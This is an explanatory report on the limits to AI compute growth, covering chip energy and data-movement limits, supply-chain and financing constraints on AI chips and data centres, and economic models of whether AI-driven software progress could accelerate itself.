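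Voltage is the most doubtful assumption, because the energy needed to charge wires depends on the square of the voltage, and chipmakers have struggled to lower voltage for twenty years. Ho and colleagues cite one analysis that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. If voltage never falls below 0.6 volts and everything else stays at its middle value, the ceiling drops by a factor of three to four. The estimate may also understate the energy used by wires, because it treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical of the whole chip.

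A ceiling on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computation can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free and reached the ceiling, and electricity prices stayed the same, the same work would cost about $15 instead of $33,000. That is a 2,200-fold reduction, or eleven halvings, which would take about 22 years at one halving every two years.

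### Moving data to and between chips

According to Ho and colleagues, reading a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 500 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation. Reading from memory is also slow compared with computing. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit multiplications and additions a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes from its memory in that time, so it has to use each byte about 300 times to run at full speed.

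Large matrices, or tables of numbers, make that possible. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers, which is about n/3 multiplications for each number moved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that an H100 needs matrices of about 900 by 900 to work at full speed. This minimum size is rising because arithmetic speed is growing faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth doubles about every four years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, while Rahman found that arithmetic speed doubles every 2.3 years. At these rates, bandwidth grows about sixfold in ten years and arithmetic speed about twentyfold.

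Training on many chips cuts the tables into smaller pieces. At each training step, a language model processes a batch of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and the chips then adjust all its parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. Developers can give each chip a different part of the batch, a different group of the model's layers, or a slice of each table, and they usually combine these methods. Falcon-180B's developers, for example, used 4,096 chips by dividing the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the tables 8 ways. With every further division, each chip does less arithmetic for each number it moves, and the chips exchange results more often.

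Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among a given number of chips. They assumed three months of training on H100s and counted a run as efficient if the chips achieved at least 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. Runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP fell below that level. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI reported that the largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and expected developers to reach the limit in around three years. That 400-fold increase would take closer to four years at the growth rate Epoch AI assumed, four- to fivefold a year.

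Epoch AI revised the estimate in the same article. The first estimate assumed that batches could grow only slowly as models became larger, because beyond a certain size a bigger batch adds little to what the model learns in a step. A study published days before the article had found that useful batches grow faster than that. With the study's formula in the simulator, efficiency starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 150 times the first estimate. An even more favourable formula, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

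The revised limit is unlikely to matter soon. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI judged that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by the end of the decade, which is above the first estimate but well below the revised one. Cost may stop developers earlier. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### The latency wall

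Developers can compensate for a shortage of bandwidth by adding more chips if they accept lower efficiency. Delays are harder to overcome because each training step can't start until the previous one finishes, and the model's layers have to run in order within each step.

Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of compute. With B tokens in a batch, training takes 20N/B steps. Each layer needs about two matrix multiplications on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, and each of these has a minimum delay t, however many chips share the work. A model with n layers therefore needs at least 4 × n × t per step, and the whole run has to fit into the time available:

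(20N / B) × 4 × n × t ≤ training time

Epoch AI assumes a delay of nine microseconds, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training. A step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so there is time for about 1.8 billion steps. The largest model that can finish training in that time has a little under 400 trillion parameters and requires about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The wall's position depends heavily on the assumptions. The largest possible run grows with the square of B/n, so doubling the batch or halving the number of layers quadruples it. Both are changes to training method, on which researchers have published little. But many developers train smaller models on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which takes more steps for the same compute and makes the largest possible run smaller.

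Both data-movement limits apply to a single training run in which all the chips work in step. Copies of a finished model can answer different questions without exchanging data, so these limits do not restrict how many copies a company can run at once.

### Ways round the limits

Chipmakers have several ways to pack transistors more densely or deliver power to them better. Backside power is the closest to general use. Chips have traditionally carried power and signals in the same layers of wiring above the transistors. Moving the power wiring to the back leaves more room for signals and gives power a shorter path. Ohara's *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力!* (2026) reports that Intel already makes its own processors this way, including Panther Lake, with its 18A process. TSMC plans its first such process, A16, for 2027, and Samsung is further behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps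 for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

Stacked transistors are still in the laboratory. CMOS logic uses two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side, and placing one on top of the other saves area. Designers measure the height of a standard circuit block in wiring tracks. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* puts this height at six tracks for TSMC's N2 generation, 4.5 for the last generation before stacking and three once transistors are stacked. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most large chipmakers, expects stacking to arrive around 2032.

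IBM has made a demonstration chip with 100 billion transistors, twice the density of its 2021 device, according to TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET*. IBM's papers report either 50 per cent more performance or 70 per cent better energy efficiency. The 2021 device used a type of transistor that TSMC first put into volume production four years later, with N2. A similar delay for the new chip's stacked transistors would put them in AI chips in the early 2030s. Doubling density in five years would be far slower than Moore's law.

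Whole dies can also be stacked, as they already are in the memory beside an AI chip. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* proposes splitting the processor into layers, each made with the process that suits it best, and joining them with vertical connections. This would shorten many wires, though the inner layers would be harder to cool. This design is one option on imec's roadmap for a generation several steps beyond N2.

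Optical links carry data as light, which avoids charging a long wire for every bit, and bringing the light closer to the chip would shorten the wire that remains. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that if all the chips in a cluster could communicate as fast as those within one server, their first estimate would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Also cutting all delays to a tenth would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. Optics alone cannot remove the delays, because light takes a microsecond to travel 200 metres in a glass fibre and much of the nine-microsecond delay occurs inside the chips.

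Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches that could get below Landauer's limit. Its circuits keep enough information to run each calculation backwards, so they don't have to erase bits. They also raise and lower voltages gradually, which makes them slower but allows most of the energy to be recovered. An engineer at the start-up Vaire Computing explained to FirstPrinciples that running such a chip at half speed cuts its power to about a quarter, so two of them can do the work of one full-speed chip for half the power.

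Vaire's test chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. It contained only simple circuits, and Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* reports that the company was still at the proof-of-concept stage in April 2026. The economics are also poor for now, because at Ho and colleagues' prices a buyer would spend another $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500 of electricity. That could change if chips became much cheaper or electricity much scarcer.

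Physics limits how much computation a chip can do with each joule, but not how many chips companies build or how well their programs use them. Reaching that limit would take several times longer than the roughly three years a government may need to bring a rule into force. Over those three years, money, factories and electricity are more likely than physics to hold back AI hardware.

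## Industry records: what limits the supply of AI computing power

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies spend more on each model. In 2024 and 2025, a shortage of electricity most often held companies back. In 2026, the tightest limit is usually the output of a few chip and memory factories, which take years to expand. Training compute doubles every five months, while the world's supply of new AI chips doubles every nine, so training compute can't keep growing faster than the chip supply indefinitely.

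### Four growth rates

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI worked out the rate for the largest site in June.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | What Epoch AI counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5×, since 2020 | 5.2 months | FLOP used to train the leading language models |
| Training cost | 3.5× | 6.6 months | cost of training those models |
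| New chip capacity | 2.5×, since 2024 (about 6× in 2023) | 9 months | combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter |
| Largest data centre | about 3.3×, since August 2024 | 7 months | computing capacity at a single site |

Researchers estimate the FLOP used to train each model and fit a trend to the models that ranked among the five largest when they came out. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold annual growth in training compute. Broader sets of models going back to 2010 give somewhat lower rates, 4.1-fold in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and 4.4-fold in an analysis by Epoch AI. The trend is least certain in its most recent part, because the leading companies have disclosed little about their models since early 2025.

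Training cost is essentially the number of chip-hours a run takes multiplied by the cost of a chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates new capacity by working out from company accounts how many chips of each type were sold, then multiplying those numbers by each chip's performance. The sixfold growth in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and that any slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

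The known data centre with the most computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its capacity is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, while the record in September 2024 was 100,000. Epoch AI finds such sites through permits, company statements and satellite images. Where it doesn't know the number of chips, it estimates the site's electrical capacity from the visible cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of these power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In that ranking, Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. The New Carlisle site's capacity exceeds the city of San Diego's average power use, but its chips do less computation per watt than those at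 Colossus 2.

### How much comes from better chips

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the computation each dollar buys, so the two growth rates multiply. Costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Better chips (a factor of 1.49) and higher spending (a factor of 3.5) multiply to about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated. The logarithm of 1.49 is 0.40 and that of 3.5 is 1.25, so better chips account for 0.40 out of 1.65, or about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the other three-quarters.

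The agreement is partly luck, because the price-performance figure covers only 2023 to 2025. Over a longer period, chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Using that rate would give a product of about 4.6 and reduce the chips' share to about a sixth. Whether the chips' share is a sixth or a quarter, denser transistors supplied only part of it.

Some of the extra money paid for longer runs. Epoch AI has split the growth since 2018 by cause. Each year, the chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. In logarithmic terms, faster chips accounted for just over a quarter of the growth, more chips for about two-fifths and longer runs for about a third. The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the measured 4.2, because data on some models are incomplete.

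Epoch AI thinks training runs are unlikely to exceed a year, because a laboratory would rather start again with better methods than finish a run on outdated ones. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power behind the largest runs was growing only about 2.4-fold a year. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would double every nine or ten months at that rate.

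If spending on each run also stopped growing, improvements in price-performance would be the only remaining source of growth, and the doubling time would rise from about 5 months to about 21.

Better chips matter more for the industry as a whole. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.7. Multiplying this by 1.49, the yearly gain from better chips, gives 2.5, which matches the measured yearly growth in new chip capacity. Better chips account for more than two-fifths of that growth.

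### Laboratories are taking a larger share

Training runs could outgrow the world's chip supply for so long because the leading laboratories started with a small share of it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had data centres with 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

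By the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation. The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran other companies' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media users. These shares are rough because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how those companies divide their chips between AI research and everything else.

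If the two leaders have a fifth of the world's compute and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the total triples, they will have four-fifths of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. For the whole industry's compute to quadruple each year, companies would have to multiply their spending by about 2.7 annually (4 divided by 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, they would spend $7 trillion in 2029, over 6 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

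Compute spending at the leading AI companies has not slowed yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### The chip supply chain

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory. Making more chips requires more of everything in the table. The lead times come mainly from a 2025 article by Epoch AI and from *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

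| Link | Main suppliers | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | 12–18 months for delivery, about 2 years until the chip factory benefits |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC | 2–4 years to build a factory, 4–5 with permits and preparation |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | output nearly doubled during 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | several years for a new factory |
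| Electricity | utilities, on-site plants | 2–3 years for a very large power plant |
| Data centres | cloud companies, developers | about 2 years to reach a gigawatt |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the finest patterns, and chip and memory factories compete for them. Demand is so strong that customers have reportedly offered to buy the machines for SK Hynix, the Korean memory maker, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

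AI companies long found it easy to get more leading-edge wafers because they could outbid phone makers. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced processor wafers, Epoch AI estimates. That share can double three times at most. The room for growth is shrinking quickly because Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newest chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100 per cent since late that year. TSMC has postponed maintenance to keep them going. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre lines through 2028 and all the output of its planned fourth factory in Arizona, on which construction had not begun when CNAS published its report in May 2026.

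Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. It places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. That nearly fivefold increase largely cleared the bottleneck, although analysts reportedly cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a packaging shortage.

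Memory then became the tightest constraint. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI chips, takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Newer AI chips also need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025.

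The shortage has spread well beyond AI. Some memory prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, and CNAS cites forecasts that in 2026 the personal computer market will shrink by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent. Epoch AI expects memory to remain scarce through 2027, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

The manufacturers could have avoided some of this by investing earlier, but TSMC and the big memory companies spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. During the pandemic, customers had placed duplicate orders to secure enough chips, and the factories built to fill those orders were later partly idle. Price collapses have reduced the number of large memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real and that careless expansion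 would be a disaster for the company.

These limits are somewhat flexible. Broadcom, the chip company that supplies Google's chips to customers and data centres, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, their combined computing capacity doubled in three months, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Even so, Epoch AI wrote in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

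### Power and construction

A finished chip can't be used without a building and a power supply. Epoch AI finds that a site takes about 2.1 years to go from the first visible clearing of land to being able to draw one gigawatt. The dates are approximate because satellite images and permits come at irregular intervals, and the researchers usually assume that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

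AI's total demand for electricity is still modest by the standards of the largest countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the worldwide power use of AI data centres at roughly 30 gigawatts, equal to about 2.5 per cent of America's generating capacity, a quarter of Japan's and 90 per cent of Britain's. The difficulty is getting a gigawatt to one place quickly, which is why American companies prefer states such as Texas, with plenty of natural gas and fewer rules.

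The main limit also differs by company. In late 2025 Microsoft named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that theirs had shifted from power to chips. CNAS points out that each shortage can worsen the other. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, and chipmakers respond to weaker orders by building fewer factories. Suppliers of turbines, transformers and switchgear are cautious for a similar reason. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, their factories pay off at normal profit margins only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

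### Will longer lead times slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in AI computing power would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. A laboratory can rent $10 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying several hundred million dollars' worth takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project.

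Longer projects slow growth only if investors fund one step at a time. Because the returns are uncertain, the article assumed that investors would increase their stake about tenfold, wait for the resulting products to earn money, and then decide on the next step. Each wait would be longer than the last. At the growth rate of the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but with these delays the article expected it around 2035.

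So far the laboratories have sped up. The article estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, based on spending of about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. The company's president has since testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The article also forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

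The article's lead times were about right, since a gigawatt site takes around two years. Its weak assumption was that investors would wait. Companies started several huge sites at the same time and borrowed against income they didn't yet have. Investors also saw evidence from revenue much sooner than the article assumed. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later.

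The argument was more accurate for companies further up the supply chain. Chip and memory makers did wait for proof of demand, and their low investment in 2023 and 2024 led to the shortage of 2026. Growth at the largest sites also shows signs of slowing. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would pass 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, well above Hyperion's planned capacity. Any site that large would probably have to be under construction already, though Epoch AI may have missed some. The prediction of a slowdown was therefore premature, but it may still prove right for the industry as a whole.

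### The 2024 estimate for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of how far training could grow by 2030. It examined four possible limits:

- Power: 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts, and up to 2 × 10³⁰ for a run spread over several regions.
- Chips: about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 100 million H100-equivalents, although the number of chips available could be anything from 20 to 400 million.
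- Data: 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, depending on how much text, images and video developers can use.
- Delays between chips: 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP.

It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second. This order matches what companies reported from 2024 to 2026.

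There should be enough chips for a run of that size. By the same arithmetic, it needs about 22 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If yearly sales of computing capacity keep growing 2.5-fold, the total sold will exceed 800 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. Even if yearly sales grow by only half each year, roughly what better chips alone would deliver, the total will reach about 180 million, and one run would need about an eighth of that. Supplying enough power is harder. Epoch AI put the requirement at 6 gigawatts, but the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. A developer would have to build a larger site or link several.

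It is less certain that anyone is on the way to such a run. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From there, fivefold growth a year would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029, and 2.5-fold growth would reach it around the start of 2032. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that laboratories had paused the growth of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, because they had too few chips and had found that training finished models to reason gave similar gains for much less. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the magazine that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

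### Who pays

Five companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. Investment in computing infrastructure made up 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

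AI laboratories have even less cash of their own, so they rely on other companies' credit. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. The largest part, $34.5 billion, funds a separate company that buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to pay off the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom, which profits from every chip, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the loans.

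This guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 per cent, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Google gives similar support to five data centres, for which developers have borrowed another $15.2 billion.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading laboratories, but The Information has described capital as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey estimate that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. It calculates that total investment could approach $7 trillion. Spread over 2026 to 2030, that would be $1.4 trillion a year, about 40 per cent above the rate for 2026. Lenders could probably supply this while AI revenue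 is growing so fast. But Anthropic's loans depended on guarantees from two suppliers that also earn money from its growth, so a slump in AI would hurt Anthropic and its guarantors at the same time.

A slump wouldn't stop sites that are already funded, so any effect on computing capacity would probably take a year or more to appear. Even then, the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, and spending then stays flat. The past year's purchases make up two-thirds of the stock. The same money now buys 49 per cent more computing power, so the next year's purchases roughly equal everything already installed. The stock therefore doubles in that year and grows almost sixfold in three. If spending instead fell by half and stayed there, the stock would still more than triple in three years. Both projections assume that chips keep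 improving at the same rate and that few old ones are retired.

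## Economic models: whether AI progress can speed itself up without better chips

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. If each better system helps produce the next one sooner, AI progress could accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. Economists have worked out how strong this feedback must be to sustain an acceleration and have tried to measure it. Most of their estimates are close to that threshold, but they drop well below it if research depends heavily on computing power for experiments. In a rough calculation from September 2026, the feedback was still too weak to sustain an acceleration but was probably getting stronger.

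### Three feedback loops

Researchers at Forethought distinguish three loops, which take very different amounts of time:

- Software: AI finds better training methods, data or code, and developers use them to build better AI. Training a new model takes weeks to months. Some improvements, such as faster code for running a model, take effect almost at once.
- Chip design: AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. Existing factories can make the new designs, but engineers have to test them, produce them in quantity and install them, so each round takes a year or more.
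- Chip production: AI, and eventually robots, help to build more chip factories. Each round takes several years.

A government may need three years to bring a rule into force. In that time, a software loop with three-month rounds would complete twelve rounds, a chip-design loop three at most, and a factory loop perhaps one. Most of the models therefore concentrate on software. A software loop would also be hard to notice from outside, because it needs no new buildings that a satellite could photograph.

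### When a loop speeds up

Let A be the level of software, meaning how much research AI can do on a given stock of chips, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Most models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × R^λ

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, doubling effort raises the growth rate by only 52 per cent, because some researchers try the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, doubling A lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent if effort stays the same.

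Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the doubling times for λ = 0.6, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

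| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth in 3 years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | about 170× | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 64× | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 | about 24× | 10 years |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into seven and a half years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Real software would run into some limit before then, but writers on the subject still call this kind of self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion. In the last row, progress gradually fizzles out.

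The difference matters less over three years than those labels suggest. Software that improves 24-fold while a legislature works on a rule would be a serious problem for lawmakers, even though the software's growth is slowing. How long the first doubling takes matters at least as much as r, and it depends on how many AI researchers the existing chips can run.

### What falling returns look like

Moore's law is the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), the productivity of chip research fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years.

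AI research has the same problem, because researchers can make each discovery only once. For example, developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data.

Progress can still accelerate when returns are falling. Chip density doubled every two years, while the effort needed to sustain that pace doubled every ten. By the same equation, r for chip density was about 5, so keeping each doubling on schedule took only about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before. Progress would have accelerated sharply if chips had done their own research and doubling their density had doubled the number of researchers. But people did the research, and each new generation of chips took years to develop and manufacture.

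### Published estimates of r

The same reasoning gives a way to estimate r. If software improves at a steady rate, the growth in effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each year AI models become about 2.5 times as efficient to run and the staff of the leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, r, is 1.07.

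Other researchers have studied different fields and measured effort in different ways. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, measured effort by counting the research papers published in each field. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden looked at computer vision in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, and Ege Erdil and two co-authors studied computer chess. The ranges in the table are mostly 90 or 95 per cent intervals.

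| Field | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and co-authors | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Training language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The data are also poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of wiring networks that was used in computer vision before language models. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses university research, which has probably grown more slowly. If so, total research effort has grown more slowly than company staff, and the true r is higher than estimated.

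Measurements of software progress vary even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly gains ranging from threefold to tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate instead of the threefold one would roughly double r.

The equation itself may not apply to an intelligence explosion. Jones devised it for economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would increase them by factors of thousands. It also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it predicts that enough of them could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run. Finally, it treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development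 of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Research also needs chips

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other preparatory work. If the stock of chips were fixed, millions of AI researchers might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

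How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If research compute K and research labour L have equal weight, a common formula is

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

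Suppose both inputs equal 1 today and K stays fixed. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). This limit is 2 when σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 16 when σ = 0.8 (ρ = −0.25).

| Elasticity σ | Pace with 10× the labour | With 1,000× | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 8.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no ceiling |

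Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies a maximum of five to six times the present pace. It concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Manufacturing studies compare factories whose ratios of labour to capital vary about twofold, so they are a poor guide to a change of many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more able or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best researcher. Estimates over longer periods also find higher elasticities, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson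 thinks AI systems doing research could reorganise in days or weeks.

His most important argument is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Because both inputs double, the pace in the formula doubles whatever the elasticity is, which removes the ceiling.

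This works only if small experiments are informative enough. A sceptic can reply that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest training runs, and that a laboratory that always trains the largest model it can will never have the computing power for many of them. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a rigid limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is weak, because the number of researchers grew rapidly in the same years and may have made up for the fall in experiments.

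Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 and a ceiling of at least 32 times the present pace. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. The conclusion depends partly on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times the present pace is implausible.

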